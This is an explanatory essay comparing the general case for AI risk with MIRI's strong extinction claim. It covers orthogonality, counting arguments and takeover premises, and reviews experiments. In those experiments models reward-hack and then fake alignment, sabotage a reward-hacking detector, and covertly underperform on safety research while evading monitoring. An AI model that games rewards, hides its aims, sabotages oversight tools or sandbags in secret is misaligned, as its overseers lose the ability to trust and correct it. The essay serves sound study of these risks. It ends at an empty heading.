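# What strong claims about extinction from artificial general intelligence add to the general case for AI risk

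## The general risk case and the stronger claim of the Singularity Institute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that humans can do. The general risk case is that AGI will bring serious dangers, possibly including human extinction, as well as great benefits, such as cures for diseases. Many people who have thought about AGI expect this. A smaller group, which formed around the American writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the 2000s, holds the much stronger view that building advanced AI without a special guarantee of safety would very probably end the human race. Yudkowsky co-founded the group's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

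People who accept the general risk case can keep building AGI if they are careful. If they accept the strong claim, they have to stop until AGI can be guaranteed safe, and they have good reason to stop everyone else too.

Much of the debate concerns superintelligence, a step beyond AGI. The Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which is good at only one thing, and the scientific community, which Bostrom thought too loosely integrated to count as an intellect. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* uses a more demanding definition, AI that can substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity, including military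 activity. An AI that meets Bostrom's definition by beating any single person at everything might still lose to several billion people acting together. MIRI's definition more or less rules out that possibility, because it requires the AI to far surpass humanity as a whole at war.

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humans generally, want. In the 2000s the Institute's term was Friendly AI, meaning an AI designed so that its goals stay good for humans even as it improves itself.

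Many people took the danger seriously without backing the Institute. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2010) saw "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and regretted that many laughed the subject off, but did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors.

### The "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel distinguished the two positions in October 2010. He was an AI researcher who had held the title of Director of Research at the Institute and was still an adviser there. In 2008 the Institute and his company Novamente had provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. When he blogged about his AGI work in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute left many comments warning that he would kill everybody if he succeeded. He replied with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010).

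In Goertzel's wording, the Scary Idea is that progress toward advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He said that many people had expressed the idea in many ways and that he was trying to be fair to them.

He used "involuntary" to exclude a future in which people choose to turn themselves into something more than human, which he hoped to do himself. "Provably" was harder to define, and he complained that people who used the word rarely tried. A mathematical proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so his best guess was that the word described an AGI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments plus assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. He did not know whether that party would be most scientists or the Institute itself.

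In the full text, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carries, Goertzel agreed that AGI has significant risks as well as dramatic benefits, and that in the worst case it could wipe out humanity. He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI could too. He was more worried about malicious people using early AGI for massive destruction than about an AGI escaping control by itself. But he disputed the argument about probability, because showing that a frightening outcome could happen does not show that it probably will.

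He could find no such argument written down, so he built one from conversations and from what the Institute's circle had put online. It has four ingredients:

1. A mind drawn at random from the space of all possible minds would very rarely be friendly to humans. It might ignore them entirely and be willing to reuse their molecules.
2. Human value is complex and fragile. An AGI with roughly human values may therefore not be good enough, and is likely to diverge rapidly into something with little or no respect for those values.
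3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely. The system improves itself over and over, its intelligence grows massively, and humans have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that starts from anything other than a "provably Friendly" design is highly likely to produce a system that does not respect humans' right to exist.

According to the argument, a developer who picked a mind at random would be unlikely to get a friendly one, because friendly minds are rare. Real developers would try to build a friendly one, but human value is fragile, so a system with almost the right values would still be unfriendly. A hard takeoff would leave no time to notice and correct the error, and the system would be too powerful for anyone to switch off. A developer without a proof of friendliness would therefore do not much better than one who picked a mind at random. Goertzel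 granted that this "makes sense, if you accept the premises". He found the point about random minds reasonably plausible but agreed much less with the other three.

### Whether the Institute really held it

A critic's reconstruction of a view can caricature it. The best check on this one is *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel's exchange between January and March 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director.

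Muehlhauser and Goertzel began with what they agreed on. Both thought AGI was likely this century and would completely transform the world. They also saw it as a potential existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future, and thought a good outcome would take careful effort. Muehlhauser then brought up a recent paper he had written with his colleague Anna Salamon. Goertzel accepted its three main claims: human-level AI has a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, vastly superhuman AI may well follow, and an uncontrolled "intelligence explosion" could destroy everything people value. He called this "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", after the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence advances beyond human understanding. He said the last claim was so hedged that it was almost obvious.

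According to Goertzel, the Institute's people went much further in person. In 2010, Salamon gave a guest lecture to a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was "ALMOST SURE" to destroy humanity. When asked why, she said that friendly minds were rare. He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind, and she argued instead that the risk was at least above zero and that, with such stakes, it was better to be safe than sorry. This replaced the strong claim with the general risk case. Goertzel said he had had much the same argument with several other people from the Institute, and years earlier with Yudkowsky.

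This account rests on Goertzel's memory, and he said that he was paraphrasing. He had asked the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was a shared intuition without a rigorous argument behind it. Muehlhauser replied publicly that the idea was commonly held at the Institute and that nobody had yet published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction. He planned to write up the arguments for whatever he ended up believing once he had worked through them. His reply confirms that Goertzel had the conclusion right, but the four ingredients remain Goertzel's best guess at the reasoning behind it.

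Some readers thought the reasoning was clear. One commenter under the dialogue summarized it in a few lines and added a step that Goertzel's version lacks, in which the AI comes to understand its own workings during a hard takeoff and its goals are fixed from then on. If that is right, any errors in the goals at that point are permanent.

### The list of 2013 and the book of 2025

Yudkowsky gave the Institute's premises a more orderly form in 2013, in MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*. The theses are meant as purely factual claims about AI:

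- **Intelligence explosion.** A sufficiently smart AI can quickly make large gains in ability and reinvest them, for instance by improving its own algorithms or by buying or stealing server time. It reaches very high levels of intelligence before these quick gains run out.
- **Orthogonality.** The space of possible minds contains agents with almost any set of preferences, and such agents can be powerful and effective. One of them might want only as many paperclips as possible.
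- **Convergent instrumental goals.** Most final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means. A galaxy full of happy people takes matter and energy, and so does a galaxy full of paperclips.
- **Complexity of value.** Even an idealised account of what humans want has high Kolmogorov complexity, which is to say that the shortest computer program able to produce it would be long. A goal picked at random will not match it by luck.
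- **Fragility of value.** Getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value. Yudkowsky compares it to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which does not reach someone 90% similar to him.

Two lemmas are supposed to follow. The first is that giving a self-improving AI a bundle of good-sounding aims will end badly. For example, an AI told to make people happy would turn their pleasure centres up to maximum. Yudkowsky's proposed solution, which Bostrom calls "indirect normativity", is to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better. The second lemma, the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness", is that people can build a Friendly AI, but it takes a lot of additional work, partly because its goals have to survive something like a billion rounds of self-modification. A less careful project could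 set off an intelligence explosion without doing any of that work. MIRI concluded that the basic research should start early and that a careful project should have an advantage over careless ones.

The 2013 list's main addition to Goertzel's ingredients is the thesis about instrumental goals. Goertzel's version mentions the reuse of human molecules in passing, while the list gives a reason why an AI with no dislike of humans would want those molecules. The list is also more reserved, since it does not contain the word "extinction" and gives no probability of disaster. Yudkowsky states orthogonality there as a claim about which minds could exist, which leaves open how often developers would produce the bad ones.

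The most forceful statement came twelve years later, from Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and something like the present understanding of AI, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They add that they do not mean this as hyperbole. The title omits the qualifiers about techniques and understanding, but Soares kept both when the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked him outright whether superhuman AI would kill everyone.

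Like "provably" in 2010, the qualifiers specify an exception to the claim. The book's exception is wider, because it allows for a superintelligence made safe by some future science that falls short of proof. Goertzel's version starts with AGI and needs a hard takeoff to produce anything that could kill everyone, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares start with a superintelligence already built, so their conditional does not depend on how quickly it arrived.

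### What makes the claim stronger

The strong claim goes beyond the general risk case in the probability of the disaster, in its completeness, and in the remedy it demands.

The general case for AI risk does not require a high probability of extinction. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that even a chance of about 1% would deserve very serious attention, given how much is at stake. In 2023 many senior AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for treating the "risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 2% could sign it. MIRI's *The Problem* quotes the statement and adds MIRI's own view that, with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's research leaders put the chance above 90% unless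 governments step in. MIRI is still far more confident about this than most people in AI safety. *Book Review*, an Astral Codex Ten essay on the 2025 book, recounts how the blogger, who had been giving out AI safety grants, asked MIRI why he should fund it in particular. MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". He wrote that most people in AI safety, himself included, are "uncertain and confused".

The stronger claim also requires that everyone die, which is easier to overlook. Early AGI in the hands of a terrorist could kill millions and leave billions alive. A superintelligence could serve only the people who commissioned it, or build what Bostrom called a false utopia, in which something essential to human flourishing is permanently lost. His term "existential risk" covers the false utopia as well as extinction, because it includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction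 is a narrower outcome and needs more argument. The fragility thesis of 2013 does not establish it alone. Yudkowsky's example there is an alien species that shares almost all human values but has a much weaker sense of boredom, and so spends most of its computing power replaying one perfect experience. Nearly all the value is lost without anyone dying. To show that everyone would die, the argument also needs the thesis about matter and energy.

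The proposed remedies range from ordinary care to a worldwide ban. Goertzel wanted researchers to build early-stage AGIs, such as robot maids and artificial toddlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then let humanity choose the next step, possibly a pause. He noted that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should neither work on practical AGI projects nor publish theory on how to build one, and the Institute's own researchers were not doing practical AGI work. In 2013 MIRI wanted a Friendly AI project to finish ahead of its rivals, but by 2025 it wanted an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they can build it without destroying humanity.

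A person's position on one of these scales does not determine their position on the others. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% may still want a ban, because the loss would be total. In his early papers, Bostrom described a possible total loss but still recommended going ahead.

### Who stood where around 2010

Yudkowsky did not fear the Singularity at first. In a review essay on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) quotes an essay, first written in 1996, in which Yudkowsky projected the Singularity for 2021 and said he would like to do it sooner. Goertzel recalls that in the Institute's first years, Yudkowsky seemed to hope that he would personally solve the Friendly AI problem before anyone else built an unfriendly AI. Over time, he became more impressed by the difficulty of the problem, and by 2010 the strong claim was common among his colleagues.

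Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had supplied one premise of the Singularity Institute's argument. His 2008 paper on "basic AI drives" argued that advanced AIs would tend to preserve and improve themselves whatever their final goals, and the 2013 list cites it for instrumental convergence. That thesis is not an estimate of how likely extinction is, and Goertzel did not count Omohundro among either the believers in the Scary Idea or the doubters.

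Goertzel said that most knowledgeable futurists who had close contact with the Institute's perspective rejected the Scary Idea. He named the economist Robin Hanson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Bostrom, but quoted none of them. Kurzweil and Goertzel were both advisers to the Institute. When Muehlhauser later stressed that "we are not Kurzweil", he was talking about forecasting methods, not doom.

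Bostrom's own papers partly support what Goertzel said of him. In 2002 Bostrom listed ways in which intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humans might be living. He put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes at 25% or more. He also thought it desirable to get superintelligence early, because it would help against the other dangers. A year later he accepted much of what the Institute believed. He wrote that superintelligence might emerge within days of human-level AI, might be unstoppable, and might have no goal except making paperclips. He thought its top goal should be friendliness, a term for which he cited Yudkowsky. He still concluded that humanity would minimise its overall risk by building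 superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

The absence of the strong claim from both papers supports Goertzel, but neither paper rejects it. The claim is about what happens when people build AI *without* a guarantee, so a person could believe it and still hope that careful builders would succeed first. A fourth place on the list could also reflect confidence in the builders. The papers show that in the early 2000s Bostrom held most of the premises but did not draw the conclusion in print. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter that Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote together around 2011, treats safety as a set of challenges to meet.

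Goertzel read Bostrom differently after *Superintelligence* was published in 2014. He wrote in the 2015 essay that no sentence in the book states outright that AGI from ordinary science and engineering would probably kill all humans, but that he heard this undertone throughout, starting with the chapter title "Is the default outcome doom?". He tended to agree with both men that a human-level AGI with friendly goals, left free to modify itself, would probably drift away from those goals. He partly agreed that it would end up with goals that have little in common with human values, but he did not accept that this would quite likely wipe out the human race.

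### The commitments

Getting from the general risk case to the strong claim requires eight commitments. Some are explicit in the lists of 2010 and 2013. Others became explicit later, such as the need to get alignment right on what MIRI calls the "first critical try". Each commitment has a modest version, which most people worried about AI accept, and a strong version, which the strong claim depends on.

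| Commitment | Modest version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goals | An AI can end up with goals its makers did not intend, and greater intelligence need not correct them. | Without a special guarantee, an advanced AI will almost certainly have goals that leave no place for humans. |
| Fragility of value | Some errors in an AI's values would do great harm. | Leaving out or misstating one part of human values would lose almost all the value of the future. |
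| Consistent maximisation | Capable AIs will often pursue goals persistently. | A superintelligence will be a consistent maximiser: all its choices will serve one stable ranking of outcomes. |
| Instrumental convergence | Many goals give an AI some reason to keep running and to gather resources. | Almost any goal gives a superintelligence overriding reason to take control of everything, including what humans need to live. |
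| Hard takeoff | AI can speed up AI research, perhaps a great deal. | AI will go from roughly human level to superintelligence too fast for people to react. |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A misaligned superintelligence could do enormous damage and might kill everyone. | A misaligned superintelligence would defeat the rest of the world and leave no survivors. |
| First critical try | Tests on weaker AIs are an imperfect guide to stronger ones, and some failures may be impossible to undo. | Alignment must work the first time an AI able to take over is running, and experience with weaker AIs will not be enough. |
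| Remedy | Developers should proceed with care, testing and regulation, and pause if the evidence calls for it. | Nobody should build advanced AI without proof of safety (the earlier form), or the whole world must halt its development (the later form). |

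## How an AI would come to have the wrong goals

The strong claim depends on an AI whose goals leave no place for humans. Most people who worry about AI accept that such an AI could exist. The strong claim adds that, without a special guarantee of safety, advanced AI will almost certainly have such goals. Its proponents first argued for this by imagining a mind drawn at random. They later argued from the way developers train AI, which is a better argument and one that researchers can partly test.

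### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake. The name comes from picturing intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, where almost every point stands for a possible agent. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Many people expect that a being far more intelligent than humans would also be wiser, and would see that a cruel or pointless goal was not worth pursuing, but the thesis implies that it might not.

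The thesis relies on a narrow meaning of intelligence, roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Bostrom borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because such a man could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, Bostrom argued that even if there are objective moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan superbly without being able to understand them.

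Armstrong (2013), in *General purpose intelligence*, defended a narrower version of the thesis. He wrote that the thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to describe could not function. Apart from such cases, he claimed, highly intelligent agents can have more or less any goal. His main argument was that denying this requires accepting some very strong claims. If no intelligent agent could have a certain goal, then a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with that goal would fail even with a million years and huge resources. The society could not effectively pursue the goal itself either, since a society can also act as an agent.

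Neither man claimed that bad goals are likely. In a footnote, Bostrom limited the thesis to logical possibility, so it would remain true even if every superintelligence ever built were kind. He added that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including one that respects humans. He also thought that if designers succeeded in engineering an AI's goals, the best prediction would be that it pursues those goals. Armstrong noted that real AIs will come from specific teams using specific methods, and that these teams will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. For them, he wrote, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence alone will not produce good goals.

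People in the debate have often treated the orthogonality thesis as more than a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" in which a reasonable claim about theoretical possibility ends up inflating the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom's paper does include one remark about difficulty, that an AI with a simple goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. But today's language models absorb a rough version of human preferences from human writing, and nobody knows how to make one whose only goal is to count sand.

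### Does intelligence bring good goals with it?

Some critics reject the thesis itself, or at least its relevance. Goertzel expressed tentative doubts in the text that the IEET carries. He thought a sufficiently broad intelligence might come with a sense of connection to the universe that would discourage it from crushing other sentient beings, but he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

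In their dialogue, Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed an AI whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal. Muehlhauser answered that it was not stupid by their definitions, since both men defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are. Goertzel replied that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligent system would run partly on processes that no explicit goal controls. Those processes would interact with the world and might pull the system away from some goals and toward others. He suspected that an AI able to revise its highest goals from experience would be very unlikely to settle on the Mickey Mouse goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this and said that the Singularity Institute had none for its side.

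This is an objection to the strong version, since it concerns which goals are likely. But it isn't very reassuring, because an AI that drifts away from a goal involving Mickey Mouse won't necessarily become kind, and Goertzel himself later expected friendly goals to drift too.

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argued that the case for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. To escape human control, an AI needs general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have. But the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. Humans use their general intelligence to reflect on their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds, and to change them, so a machine with far more general intelligence should be able to do this too.

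Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. In the usual story, it realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things matter more than winning at Go. An ordinary game program is harmless because it represents only the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as power supplies and human opponents. Müller and Cannon saw no reason why a system that could do this would be unable to question the goal of winning.

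The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agreed that a superintelligence could question its goals but argued that it would rarely change them. An AI needs a standard to judge whether another goal is better, and the standard it has is its present goal. If an AI that wants paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will ask which goal leads to more paperclips, and the answer will nearly always be the one it already has.

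Häggström allowed for odd exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI switches to protecting ecosystems, and might offer to maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI would then switch, for the sake of the paperclips. The Go machine can consider the thought that killing all humans is bad, but it will reject the thought as false because by "bad" it means "leading to fewer wins".

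Häggström's reply works if the AI already has one definite final goal and judges everything by it. Humans may not have such a goal. He attributed their flexibility to confusion about what they want, and left open whether they have final goals at all. An AI whose aims were similarly confused after training might also revise them. Häggström also discussed moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone's goals are, and granted that it left some questions unsettled. Even if moral realism is true, that would not guarantee human survival. Müller and Cannon remarked that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, although they did not advocate this position.

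The most recent attack, Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), argues that knowledge and values evolved together and that real intelligence needs both. For example, a bitter taste both predicts that a berry is harmful and marks it as bad, so an animal spits it out before any poison can kill it. Values also direct an animal's attention to what matters. Without them, it would face what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of checking every consequence that could matter. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have to examine 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences.

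Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learn from human text which continuations are plausible, and they pick up the writers' values along with their knowledge. He therefore sees zero probability that a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would suggest feeding people into the factory.

Chess is a poor example for Heylighen's argument, because the program AlphaZero has one fixed goal, to win, and plays far better than any human without examining 10<sup>88</sup> sequences. It learned which positions deserve attention by playing against itself, and everything it learned serves that goal. A system can therefore learn what is relevant to a goal that has nothing to do with human values. Heylighen's point about language models is stronger, because it concerns systems that people actually build and gives a reason to expect their goals to start out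 close to human ones. But his estimate of zero is much too confident, as the experiments below show.

### The random mind

None of these objections shows that a superintelligence with terrible goals is impossible, but the strong version needs it to be the normal result. The Singularity Institute's early argument for that began with an imagined map of all possible minds, which Yudkowsky (2008) described in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. Every human who ever lived fits into one tiny dot on the map, because all humans share the same brain architecture. Two AI designs could differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. Yudkowsky wanted readers to stop thinking of AIs as a natural class with a shared character. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* concludes that a claim about all possible AIs is much more dubious than a claim about at least one.

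That lesson is a good reply to people who think every intelligent machine will be kind, but it does not support a confident prediction that the machines people build will be hostile. Salamon took that further step in arguing to Goertzel's class that a mind drawn at random from the space of possible minds would have effectively no chance of being friendly.

Goertzel had objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he said he wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like architecture, raise it in a caring way, and make it part of society. He might fail, but the rarity of friendly minds does not show that he would. If only one possible mind in a trillion is friendly, someone who picks a mind at random has a one-in-a-trillion chance of success. But the chance for someone trying to build a friendly mind depends on how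 good their aim is, which the one-in-a-trillion figure doesn't measure.

Language models show that training can direct a system to a tiny part of a huge space of possibilities. Heylighen calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>2000</sup> different 500-word answers. Nearly all of them are gibberish, yet trained language models routinely write sensible answers of that length.

Supporters of the Institute saw that they needed a better answer to Goertzel's objection. A draft paper, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, began with that objection and moved the argument to the difficulty of getting human concepts into a machine. On this view, even developers who want a friendly mind will fail to build one. This is the right kind of argument for the strong version because it is about what happens when people try to make an AI friendly. The modern form of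 the argument starts from how neural networks are trained.

### Training shapes behaviour and leaves the goal open

A modern AI is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers give the network tasks, score its output, and use an algorithm to adjust the numbers so that high-scoring output becomes more likely. They do not write a goal into the numbers. The scores depend only on what the network does, so two different goals that would lead to the same behaviour during training would get the same scores.

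In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this with a simple video game. They trained a network to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the network still avoided obstacles skillfully, but it often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right instead of learning to get the coin, and the two had earned the same reward during training. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much less common. The experiment supports the argument and also shows a remedy. Developers can train on cases where the intended goal and the unintended one call for different behavior, but they have to think of those cases in advance.

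Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point on a larger scale with an analogy to human evolution:

1. Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants. In this respect it resembles a training process with a single score.
2. It did not give humans a single overriding desire for descendants. It gave them many separate drives, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, which tended to lead to more descendants in the conditions of the time.
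3. As long as those conditions lasted, following the drives and leaving descendants mostly went together.
4. Humans became intelligent enough to change their conditions. They invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners, which satisfy the drives without serving reproduction.
5. Training likewise favours any internal drives that lead to high scores. An AI that becomes much more intelligent than its trainers will also have new options, and its drives may then lead to something that its trainers never wanted.

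The analogy with evolution is good evidence that optimising for a target can produce a mind whose goals differ from that target. But it is one case, and it differs from AI training in important ways. Developers can choose examples, test for particular faults and retrain, whereas evolution had no foresight and could not examine a mind, notice a bad drive and correct it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objects that they offer extended metaphors instead of clear premises and a theory that data could refute.

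Heylighen uses the same biology to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. He agrees that drives are imperfect substitutes for fitness, since an animal may eat a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. But he argues that selection removes organisms that make such mistakes systematically, and over time adds drives that correct the earlier ones. That is true of mistakes that keep occurring while selection acts, but it does not help with an entirely new situation, as contraception was, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about new situations.

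Rob Bensinger of MIRI restated the argument in 2025 without appealing to evolution. He claimed that when an outside process optimises a mind for success, the mind tends to end up with many complex internal forces that happen to balance in a way that produces success in training. He said today's AI systems fit this description, with a mess of conflicting and sometimes very strange drives even when companies try hard to make them normal. He also argued that the companies' repairs hide the problem and leave its causes in place. For instance, a company may painstakingly train a model to behave well, only for the good behaviour to collapse when users write in Portuguese. In his view, researchers have almost no insight into why a model has the drives it has.

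This version of the argument is better than the analogy because researchers can check parts of it against real systems, but it still does not establish the strong claim by itself. Bensinger describes the link between what training rewards and what a mind finally wants as complex and contingent. That is a reason to be uncertain whether the result will be good, bad or mixed. To conclude that it will almost certainly be bad, he needs a reason to think that nearly all the goals training might produce are bad. The fragility of value would be one such reason, if a nearly right goal is as deadly as a wrong one. The other possible reason is a new kind of counting argument.

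### Counting the goals that fit

*Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form of a counting argument. If something comes from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. The random-mind argument was about all possible minds, whereas the newer one is only about networks that would do well in training. According to the newer argument, most of these networks have goals that humans would not like, because a great many goals would lead a clever AI to behave well while its developers are watching.

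The usual worry is scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while it plans to gain power for other ends. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in a long report. A schemer could want almost anything, since any ambitious goal gives it a reason to pretend for now. An honest AI needs goals close to the ones its developers intended, so there are many more kinds of schemer than of honest AI.

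Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that this reasoning would also predict, wrongly, that networks almost always overfit, meaning that they memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. There are vastly more ways to set a network's numbers so that it labels its training photographs correctly and new ones wrongly than ways to get both right. Yet trained networks usually do well on new photographs. The training algorithm does not choose evenly among all the networks that fit the examples, so the number of networks of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training will produce.

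Some readers objected that networks generalise well only because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so. Before then, people would have been right to expect overfitting, and these readers said that research on scheming is still at that early stage. This is a fair objection to drawing too much optimism from the comparison, but it also implies that counting can't settle whether AIs will scheme, because the answer depends on how good the methods are.

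A more important difference is that a network that generalises well to new photographs usually does so on photographs much like those it was trained on, while the worry about goals concerns situations unlike any in training. The network that ran past the coin shows that generalisation can fail in such situations. Belrose and Pope are right that counting provides no probability of disaster, but their comparison does not show that trained goals will carry over safely to completely new situations. Evidence on both questions has to come from the goals that training actually produces.

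### Experiments on goals that training did not intend

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the new model about topics unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The new model's rate was considerably lower on a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

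The researchers also trained two models for comparison, and both stayed normal. One was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user in its examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to change the model's character. The change apparently depended on the assistant in the examples deceiving its user.

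The experiment refutes Heylighen's figure of zero. GPT-4o had learned from an enormous amount of human writing and OpenAI had then trained it to behave well, yet a small set of examples was enough to make it call for humans to be enslaved. The result also supports the general idea that training can change a model's aims in ways the training examples do not mention. But the researchers trained the model to do something harmful, whereas the strong version is that goals will go wrong when developers are trying to train good behaviour.

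In a follow-up paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined such models and found an internal pattern associated with morally bad characters. This pattern, which they called a "toxic persona", strongly controlled the misaligned answers. The models seem to have adopted a type of character they had learned from human writing, which fits badly with the idea that an AI's goal would be drawn from a vast space of alien goals. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

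Anthropic came closer to ordinary training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. A model told to write a working program might, for instance, make the test report success without running properly. The researchers gave a model documents that described such tricks and then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks on which the tricks worked. The model learned to cheat. At about the same point, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded:

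- When the researchers asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims.
- When they asked it to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Standard safety training then made the model behave well in ordinary conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out longer tasks with tools. This result fits Bensinger's complaint about repairs that only hide a problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues had much more success when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on almost every task, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Apparently, cheating leads to broader misbehavior mainly when the model believes it is breaking the rules. The finding gives developers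 a practical tool, but it also shows that a model's behavior can depend heavily on a sentence or two of instructions whose importance nobody would have guessed.

The researchers in these studies set out to create a problem, but *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports one in GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI had meant to behave well. Staff noticed that the model sometimes dropped working solutions or made up obstacles when helping with safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks and changed the stated purpose. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when told the work was for safety research and about 16% when told it was for improving AI capabilities. It did not admit that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect it.

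This is the best of these cases for the strong version. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores, and OpenAI could not identify the exact cause. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap. The case shows that a leading company can unintentionally train a model to act secretly against the company's wishes. But the model's aims were less alien than the argument predicts. Its poor work was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The model's objection may well have come from moral training that the developers intended, though they did not want it to act on that objection in secret.

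### Evidence that training works

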